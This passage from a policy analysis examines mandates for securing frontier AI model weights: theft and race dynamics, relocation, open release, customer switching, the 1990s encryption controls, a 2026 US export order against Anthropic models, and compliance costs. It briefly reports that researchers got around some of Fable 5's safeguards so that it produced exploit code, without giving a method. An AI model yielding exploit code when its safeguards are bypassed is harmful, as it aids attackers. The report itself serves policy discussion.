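Another participant argued that the real choice is when strong security arrives. Suppose a lab with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China immediately steals it. The US government then locks down the lab. Later models are secure, but the United States faces a rival with nearly the same research tools and must race to stay ahead. If the lab had been secure earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position. The lockdown itself might force a pause, but the participant doubted that a pause would happen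 in practice, or that it would come at the most useful moment.

In Levin's example, Country X has a model that automates 90% of AI research and could reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in eight months. Country Y has a fifth of the computing power. If Y steals the model, X fears that Y could reach superintelligence in as little as five months. If Y can't steal it, Y first needs at least 12 months to build a similar model, so X can count on 17 months instead of five. X could use that time to put over half its computing power into safety work and negotiate with Y.

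Levin's figure of five months is the low estimate for only one of the two steps Y must take, so the totals should be nearer 10 and 22 months, but the difference is still 12 months. An open-weight model would shrink that difference. If one as good as X's appeared after six months, Y could start from that model, and security would have given X only six extra months.

All this assumes that a lab can be made secure against a leading state. habryka thought this would be unprecedented and did not expect it to happen. If that is right, a mandate would do little to intensify a race between states or to give the leader more time.

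### What developers have done so far

Companies have raced hard despite imperfect security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The risk of theft has evidently not deterred heavy investment, probably in part because companies earn money by selling access, and a foreign agency with a stolen copy could not openly compete for their customers. Better weight security would therefore add little to what companies stand to earn. The argument that better security speeds up the race applies better to governments, whose military and intelligence advantages depend more on having exclusive access to a model.

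Some evidence suggests that companies care about having a lead before they slow down. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that under the February 2026 version, such pauses no longer apply if the company believes it does not lead its competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A theft that erased Anthropic's lead would thus remove a condition for pausing.

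Anthropic leads the public rankings but has not slowed its research, and METR found its progress speeding up. The delay before Fable 5's general release did not stop the company's own researchers from using such models. Anthropic may have judged that the danger did not yet justify a pause, so its policy remains untested.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, and that the heads of several rival developers soon agreed. Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. If companies will slow down only together, they may not use the time that weight security protects until a government or a binding agreement makes them.

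## How developers and customers could escape a domestic rule

A weight-security mandate applies only to companies and models within the law's reach. A developer could escape it by moving abroad or by publishing its weights, which would leave nothing to guard. Customers could switch to foreign models that the rule doesn't cover. Pollution rules and encryption raised similar worries, and the evidence from both suggests some of these escapes are much more likely than others.

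### What moves easily and what doesn't

A company can change its country of incorporation with some months of legal work, and it can send its weights abroad faster. A one-terabyte file takes just over two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Most other things a frontier developer needs are harder to move.

| What would move | How easily | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Months of legal work | Taxes, investors, and laws that apply to sales rather than to headquarters |
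| A weights file | Hours | Possibly weaker protection at the destination |
| The next training run | Months, if a foreign site has enough chips | Chip licences and scarce capacity |
| Staff | Slowly, and many would refuse | Homes, visas and rival employers nearby |
| A large data centre | Hardly at all; the company must build another | Power, permits and capital |
| Customers | Not at all | The company must keep its right to sell to them |

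Relocation pays when escaping the rule saves more each year than the move costs:

*S* > *K* / *n* + *M*

Here *S* is the yearly saving, *K* is the one-off cost of moving, *n* is the number of years over which the company spreads that cost, and *M* is the yearly profit it loses in markets it can no longer serve.

Suppose a rule costs a developer $200 million a year. Moving the whole company might cost $10 billion, or $1 billion a year over ten years, so the move would lose money even if every customer stayed. Moving only the incorporation might cost $50 million, or $5 million a year, which would save the developer $195 million a year if the law covers only companies incorporated at home. If the law covers every company that sells in the country, the developer would also have to give up its home customers to escape it, and losing $200 million a year in profit from them would cancel the whole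 saving.

The wording of the rule can therefore matter more than the cost of moving. The EU's AI Act applies to models deployed in the EU wherever the developer has its headquarters, so a developer can't escape it by moving to London or Dubai. But if a law applies only to models that are sold, a company could avoid it for its best model by keeping that model unreleased in a foreign subsidiary, using it only for research, and selling older models at home.

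AI companies have already moved abroad for other reasons. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, taking its core technical staff and laying off most of its employees in China. It had built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large data centre to leave behind. Chinese regulators still reviewed the sale after Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, so even this fairly complete move did not free the company from Chinese oversight.

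A developer can train a model abroad without relocating the company. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model there on rented servers with Nvidia chips. They went because they couldn't get those chips at home. An American developer that did the same would be leaving the country where chips are easiest to get.

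American labs also build data centers abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Power, capital and foreign customers are reason enough for such projects, even if the labs have no wish to avoid security rules. But a law covering only buildings on American soil would miss weights stored overseas, where a foreign intelligence service might be able to reach them more easily. A law that applied to developers wherever they store their weights would avoid this gap.

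### What happened with polluting industries

Environmental economists have long studied whether strict rules drive industry abroad. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence in their 2017 paper *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found that stricter rules push some trade and investment elsewhere, but that the effects are usually small and concentrated in a few industries.

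One study of American manufacturing covered 1977 to 1986. When an industry's pollution-control costs rose by 1%, net imports rose by about 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. Another study compared 42 countries and 62 industries between 1996 and 2011, using energy prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax. It found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two countries raised imports by 0.2%. Energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade.

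Regulation affects where firms locate much more when moving is easy. In New York State, counties with dirty air faced stricter federal rules than their neighbours, and between 1980 and 1990 they attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants. A factory that moves one county over keeps roughly the same workers, suppliers and customers, so a difference in rules can determine where it goes. Studies that compared whole states, which differ in many other ways, often found no effect.

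Evidence is mixed on whether strict rules push companies abroad. A study of American multinationals in the 1980s and 1990s found that those in counties with strict environmental rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. But British data showed no sign that companies with high environmental costs were more likely to open foreign subsidiaries.

A frontier lab would probably leave its data centre where it is, but it could incorporate in another country or rent computing power there for its next training run if the rule allowed it. If the pattern from manufacturing holds, a mandate would mostly affect where companies put new facilities.

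The comparison is imperfect, partly because environmental compliance costs relatively little. American manufacturers spent about 0.4% of their revenue on it in 2005, and the dirtiest industries spent about 1%. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend $200 million a year at the higher rate. Protection against the most capable states might cost much more, and nobody has studied how companies respond to a security rule of that size. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one would matter far more than losing one factory.

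### Customers who switch to foreign models

Customers can leave much more easily than developers can. A business that reaches models through a marketplace may need to change only a line or two of code to switch models. On OpenRouter, one such marketplace, Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens used by American companies in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026). That share exceeded 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 to early July, with a peak of 46%.

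OpenRouter's data expert said open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. The start-up Lindy moved all its requests from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months.

Larger companies are adapting the open models as well as renting them. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job it had previously given to Claude. The legal-technology company Harvey trained its newest model on top of Kimi K3 and says it beats Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is also switching to the open models to save money.

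Token counts make the change look bigger than it is in money. If Chinese models cost 80% less and supply 30% of the tokens, they receive only about 8% of the spending:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.08

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a service designed for switching between models. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, has broader data. Nolan reports that 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5% in January. In the same month, Anthropic's share of businesses rose to 43.5% and OpenAI's to 39.7%. Ramp's economist had not yet seen spending on either company fall. In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that many executives were experimenting with open models but few were using them at scale.

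These customers switched because of price, not weight-security law. A mandate would cause more switching only to the extent that it raised prices further. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an open one costs $2. If security added 2% to the closed model's price, the difference would grow from $8 to $8.20. A customer already paying five times as much will rarely leave over another 20 cents.

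A strict rule could affect customers more by worsening the service than by raising its price. If the rule kept weights out of foreign data centres, overseas customers would get slower answers, and some couldn't meet local laws on where their data must stay. They might then prefer to run an open model on their own servers, even if it cost the same.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that restricting access to models drives users towards providers outside Western rules, or towards private systems that nobody monitors. This is a reasonable concern about bans, but a security mandate leaves paying customers with the same access as before. A customer who does switch to an open model does not make the closed one easier to steal, whereas a factory that moves abroad to avoid carbon rules may emit as much there as it did at home. The switch does reduce the closed developer's revenue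 and end any monitoring of what the customer does.

### Publishing the weights

A developer's duty to guard weights ends when it publishes them. California's law covers "unreleased" weights and the federal draft covers "nonpublic" ones, so neither requires a company to protect weights after posting them online. The continuing burden therefore falls on developers that keep their weights closed, and they can avoid it by making public the same weights that the rules are meant to protect from theft.

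Whether a company would release its weights to avoid a security mandate depends on how much it earns by keeping the model closed. A developer that makes $5 billion a year from exclusive access won't give that up to save $200 million on security. One that makes only $100 million might, especially if an open release would attract engineers or weaken a competitor.

Many developers in that weaker position are too small to fall under the rules. But California's revenue threshold counts affiliates, so the rule can cover a large company that earns its money from advertising, shopping or cloud services, even if it makes little from selling access to a particular model. Meta and Amazon have both released open weights. For companies like these, a costly mandate could tip a close decision towards publishing a model's weights.

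Export law is also lenient towards published models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after release. This makes practical sense, but it means a developer can face stricter rules for keeping a dangerous model on its own servers than for publishing its weights.

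A legislature could remove much of this incentive by requiring dangerous models to be tested before any release, open or closed, as Amodei has proposed. A company could still avoid the cost of long-term security by publishing the weights, but only if the model passed.

### The encryption precedent

The US controls on encryption in the 1990s led to all three kinds of escape. The government treated strong encryption software as a military item and usually allowed unrestricted export only of weak versions with 40-bit secret keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home have about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

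Foreign customers had little reason to buy the weak versions when they could get strong ones elsewhere. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods.

Some development also moved abroad. In 1999 the American company RSA set up an Australian subsidiary and hired local programmers to write strong encryption, since American staff could not lawfully help. RSA kept its headquarters in the United States and moved only the work that the rule restricted, as the relocation condition would predict.

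Publishing code did more than anything else to make the US export controls on encryption look futile. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. This led to a three-year criminal investigation that ended without charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper, shipped it overseas and scanned it back into a computer. In January 2000 the US government let companies export most retail encryption products after a single technical review, and largely exempted publicly available source code from the controls.

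The encryption rules are a discouraging precedent for controls on selling software, but a weaker one against weight security. They made American products worse for foreign buyers, whereas a security mandate need not change the product at all. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but a team that small could not build a frontier model that way. The two cases are most alike when a rival publishes its weights, because once anyone can download an equally good model, guarding the closed one achieves as little as the 40-bit limit did.

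### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off a frontier model entirely. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing Fable 5, or the less restricted Mythos 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

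The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had first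 asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 did nothing to keep that particular ability from foreign intelligence services. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites a report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

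Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions behind the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence if its product might reach a hostile state's military intelligence. Commerce had often sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

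The hardest legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but not the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

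The government could argue that access to a model is equivalent to a transfer because a rival can distill the model from its answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he thought a ban on all foreign access would require showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

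No court settled the matter before the order ended. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious use and to coordinate future releases with the government. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to restore the controls. The head of its export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

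### How other countries reacted

European politicians treated the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

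The European Commission's spokesman responded more calmly, saying that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that the problem was shared, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Europe can't replace American models quickly. Nolan cites an estimate that the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and the EU's plan to triple its data-centre capacity would take five to seven years. In the meantime, the easiest alternative to an American closed model is often a Chinese open one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and that the American controls can't restrict them.

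The order's effect on demand is hard to find in the American figures. Quartz reports that the order sent many businesses looking for alternatives, but Chinese models had already accounted for over 30% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter for four months. In Ramp's data, Anthropic gained more business customers in July than any competitor. Foreign customers had more reason to leave, but neither set of figures includes them.

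### Why a security mandate is different

The June order is a poor guide to how customers would respond to weight security, because the two rules restrict different things.

| | June 2026 order | Weight-security mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use of the model by foreigners | Copying of the weights |
| Paying customers | Lost access | Keep access, perhaps at a slightly higher price |
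| Foreign staff | Need a licence to work with the model | Face the same limits on handling the file as other staff |
| What the company must do | Check every user's nationality | Secure its own systems |

A badly designed mandate could still drive some researchers abroad. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law better than access does, but points out that a control on weights would affect the many researchers at American labs who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If a security rule barred people by nationality instead of vetting them individually, some of those researchers would probably join a foreign competitor, which would speed up the leak of research methods even if the weights stayed secure.

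### Can a rule follow a developer abroad?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number and visit the warehouse to check that the buyer still has it. They have no comparable check on an online model, because a user can hide their location with a cheap privacy tool and an American can pass the model's answers to anyone.

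This objection is convincing against the June order, but much less so against a security mandate. An inspector can visit the servers that hold a closed model's weights, test their defences and count the people with access. The developer also wants to keep the weights secret, whereas a foreign user of a banned service wants to get around the ban.

The United States could use its control over chips to extend the rule to developers that leave the country. According to 2025 figures cited by Gomes, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China has about 15%. A developer avoiding both countries would have to choose among sites with about a tenth of the total, and most of those sites also depend on American chips. The US government could make security standards a condition of the licences for those chips. The German Marshall Fund argues that controls on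 frontier AI also need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea, because these countries control other essential parts of the supply chain.

Gomes would go further and build checks into chips to prove what kind of work they were doing. These checks would take years to spread because chips already in use lack them. Conditions on chip sales also give buyers a reason to find other suppliers, and after June some governments are already looking for ways to rely less on American technology.

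Washington could also use access to the American market to regulate developers that leave. It could require any company selling a closed frontier model to Americans to protect the model's weights, wherever it keeps them. Few companies could afford to lose American customers. Even Moonshot wants them. Nolan reports that it was in talks in August to let Microsoft, Amazon and Google host Kimi K3 in exchange for up to 30% of the revenue.

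Moonshot has already made Kimi K3's weights public, so a rule requiring it to secure them would have no effect. A government can discourage a closed developer from leaving by controlling access to chips and its market. But it can't stop customers from choosing an open model unless it also bans the model's use, and a user who runs the model privately could easily ignore such a ban.

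## Compliance costs and the advantage of large developers

A developer that neither moves abroad nor publishes its weights has to pay to protect them. Much of that cost is the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so it burdens small developers most. Critics suspect that this is partly why the largest AI companies support regulation.

### Why fixed costs favour size

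Before a developer can protect even one file well, it has to design a secure network, watch it day and night and hire experts to attack it. None of this depends much on sales. Other costs grow with the company, because every extra data centre needs guards and every new engineer needs vetting. With *F* as the fixed yearly cost, *R* as yearly revenue and *v* as the security cost that comes with each extra dollar of revenue, the share of revenue that goes on security is:

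*share* = *F* / *R* + *v*

Suppose a strict mandate costs every developer a fixed $300 million a year. A developer with $65 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.5% of it on compliance. One with $500 million, the threshold at which California's clause on weights begins to apply, would spend 60%. A start-up with no sales would have to use its investors' money.

A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to answer one more customer's question, so it has little direct effect on prices. It mainly affects how many developers the market can support. In a textbook model of competition, *N* identical firms share customers who spend *S* a year, and each makes *S* / *N*² before paying its fixed costs. Firms enter until that amount only just covers the fixed costs *T*, which include research and training as well as security. The number of firms is then:

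*N* = √(*S* / *T*), rounded down

The table applies this to two invented markets.

| Market | Customers' yearly spending | Fixed cost per firm before the mandate | Firms before | Firms after adding $300m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | $200bn | $5bn | 6 | 6 |
| Small specialised models | $5bn | $50m | 10 | 3 |

The mandate drives most firms out of the market for small models but none out of the frontier market, where each firm already spends far more on other things. A security cost of $2 billion, however, would reduce the number of frontier firms from six to five. On this reasoning, the main danger to competition is a frontier standard that also covers developers with low computing costs.

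Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in a single year. If five companies each spent $300 million on security, the total would be about 0.2% of that spending.

Security costs are a much heavier burden for developers near the legal thresholds. At the chip rental price used earlier, a final training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply, costs about $200 million. A company just above that threshold could spend more each year on guarding its model than it spent on the run, though it would also have spent heavily on experiments and salaries.

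### What drives the bill at each level

Dollar estimates for reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5 are hard to find. The published figures concern staff and time.

| Level | What drives the bill | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Login protection, software updates, basic training | Ordinary business costs |
| SL3 | Constant monitoring, fewer copies of the weights, outside testers | 5–10% of employees |
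| SL4 | Chips that encrypt weights in use, deeper vetting, tighter control of code | No firm figure |
| SL5 | Isolated networks, shielded buildings, new chip features, slower research | Possible by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on |

Anthropic expected the protections it introduced in May 2025, which roughly match SL3, to need about 5–10% of its employees in security or related work. This estimate comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced.

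For a developer with 5,000 employees, 5 to 10 percent of staff is 250 to 500 people. If each costs $600,000 a year in pay and overheads, the bill is $150 million to $300 million. By the same rule, a start-up with 100 employees would need only five to ten people, but that is probably too few. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes about five people after allowing for holidays and sickness, so the whole team could fill only one or two posts.

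At higher security levels, a small company can't buy some of what is required. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from an industry task force, note that memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor. Chipmakers need years to add the missing features, and developers must request them while the chips are still being designed. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips can expect chipmakers to consider its requests, but a start-up that rents a few thousand probably can't.

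The draft would keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each inside one building and cut off from the internet. The buildings would block radio signals and have interlocking doors, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. According to McKinsey, about 15% of investment in AI infrastructure goes on land, materials and site work. If the shielding and doors raised those costs by a quarter, a $10 billion data centre would cost about $375 million more, which is a large sum for most companies but under 4% of the project.

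Slower research could easily cost more than the buildings. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so researchers would have to get code tested and signed before it could access the weights. They would also have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, a 5% slowdown wastes $500 million a year. This cost grows with the research budget, so it gives large developers much less of an advantage than a fixed cost does.

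The drafters have tried to limit the disruption by letting researchers and models run experiments on a less restricted part of the isolated network. But Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, warned in *Security* that the strict separation of information common in government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". American security clearances are also too slow for the industry, and many of its essential engineers are not citizens. Thiergart left open whether a developer could serve customers from a model at SL5. If it couldn't, lost sales would be by far the largest cost, so SL5 looks more practical for a model that a company keeps for its own research.

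### What data protection, audit and defence rules did

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. Websites depend on outside suppliers for advertising, video and audience measurement, and many of these suppliers handle visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 leading sites throughout that year. They used software that visited each site as if from France and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted.

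One week after enforcement began, the sites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15% and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%. Sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so the law very probably caused it. In a second study, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 sites for 18 months and also found higher concentration, with most suppliers losing market share.

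The effect had mostly faded by the end of 2018, when both measures were back to their earlier levels except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer suppliers and concentration was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues point out that regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, which could hide a lasting effect.

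The GDPR is a loose guide to weight security because the legal risk to customers differs. Under the GDPR, websites faced legal risk when they shared data with a supplier, and a large supplier looked safer. A bank that uses a small developer's model doesn't become liable if someone steals the weights. It might still prefer a developer with a security certificate, even if the law exempts small developers from needing one.

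Audit rules are a better test of fixed costs. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to make listed companies' accounts more reliable. Government figures in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* show median audit fees of $1.14 per $100 of revenue at the smallest companies, compared with 13 cents at those worth over $1 billion. The act didn't cause the whole difference, since even a simple audit has a minimum cost. A 2025 report from Congress's audit office, GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that large companies still pay more in total, but the burden is heavier for small ones. It also found that exemptions seem to have helped small companies.

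*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates such costs from companies' behaviour. Many American rules apply only to companies whose publicly traded shares exceed a certain value. If a rule is expensive, an unusual number of companies will deliberately stay just below that value, and the size of that cluster indicates roughly how much they would pay to avoid the rule. Using thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012, the paper puts the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of the median listed company's market value.

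These costs did more to discourage private companies from listing than to drive listed companies out. A security mandate could likewise limit the growth of new developers more than it weakens existing ones. But Ewens and colleagues found that the rules explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies. At $75 million, an important Sarbanes-Oxley threshold, the clustering was modest and almost disappeared after 2009.

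The Pentagon's requirements for contractors are the closest to weight security. Contractors that handle sensitive defence information must meet cybersecurity standards, which the Pentagon checks through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, call these and similar rules a significant barrier to federal work, and some avoid it altogether.

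The Pentagon originally let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, which was cheap. Audits in 2019 found that some contractors lacked multi-factor authentication or adequate protection for sensitive information, and many now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. A government could make a weight-security mandate cheaper by letting developers certify themselves, but it would probably get less security.

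A defence contractor such as a 40-person machine shop may have no security specialist, whereas a frontier developer that can pay for a $200 million training run can hire several. The contractor can also give up defence work and keep its other customers, but a developer covered by a mandate cannot opt out while it keeps a closed frontier model.

Small organisations can find flexible rules harder to follow than detailed ones. Mitch and colleagues report that small health-care providers struggled with an American privacy law that required them to assess their own risks, because they lacked the expertise. Anthropic's proposed standard, "scaled to the consequences of compromise", could cause the same difficulty. A large developer can pay specialists to work out what the phrase requires, but a start-up might prefer a list of specific measures.

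### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025, David Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of running a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

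MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, quotes a more careful version that Sacks gave on a podcast in March 2026. He accepted that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but said its proposals would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". He mainly objected to a system in which companies need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips. In August he said that Dario Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences.

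Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered the original charge by arguing that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. Amodei responded to the August criticism by saying that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's proposed federal framework exempts any developer whose AI revenue and research spending are both modest.

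Because of the thresholds, the charge mostly fails for very small companies, but it still applies to the next tier of developers. Suppose a rule requires security that costs $300 million a year. A leading lab that already spends $250 million must add $50 million, while a challenger that spends $50 million must add $250 million. A company that has already bought most of what a rule requires can therefore gain from it, even though the rule applies equally to everyone. Anthropic may sincerely want better security and still benefit in this way.

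The largest public dispute about concentration in 2026 concerned open models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, first appeared with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent any government ban or limit on open weights.

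The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without training their own, which creates competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. They say that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. They asked the government to expand start-ups' access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Many of the signatories would profit from these policies. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models.

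That case, whatever its merits, is not an argument against weight security. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones, but a weight-security mandate burdens only closed ones. The letter lists the risk of a breach among the dangers of closed models, which is a reason to protect them better. Small closed developers have the strongest complaint, because they have to match the leaders' security while competing with free models.

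### Just below the threshold, and before the first sale

A revenue threshold creates a sudden jump in costs. Suppose a developer keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, and crossing $500 million in revenue brings a $300 million security bill. Its revenue would have to reach $1.1 billion before the extra profit covered the bill, so it might prefer to stop at $499 million. A company that triples its revenue every year would pass through that range in under nine months and would have little reason to hold back, but a slower-growing one might hold back for years.

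The jump in compliance costs is much smaller today because California sets no minimum level of security. It would become serious if lawmakers required SL3 or SL4 without changing the threshold.

The table shows how the existing thresholds apply to three hypothetical companies. The first earns $490 million a year, spends $600 million a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The second has trained a model with the same number of operations and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, but has no revenue yet. The third earns $20 million and has trained a model with 10^24 operations.

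| Weight-security duty | Just under $500m | Newcomer without revenue | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Federal draft | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU Code, if the company signs it and offers the model in Europe | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Anthropic's proposal | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

The EU's code, Anthropic's proposal, California's rule and the federal draft all exempt small developers, so the claim that these rules would crush tiny start-ups is wrong. A well-funded newcomer with no sales is a harder case. The EU's code and Anthropic's proposal would make it pay for security before it had any revenue, though a company that can raise $1.5 billion a year for research can probably raise more for security. California's rule and the federal draft would exempt it, so no law would require it to secure a frontier model.

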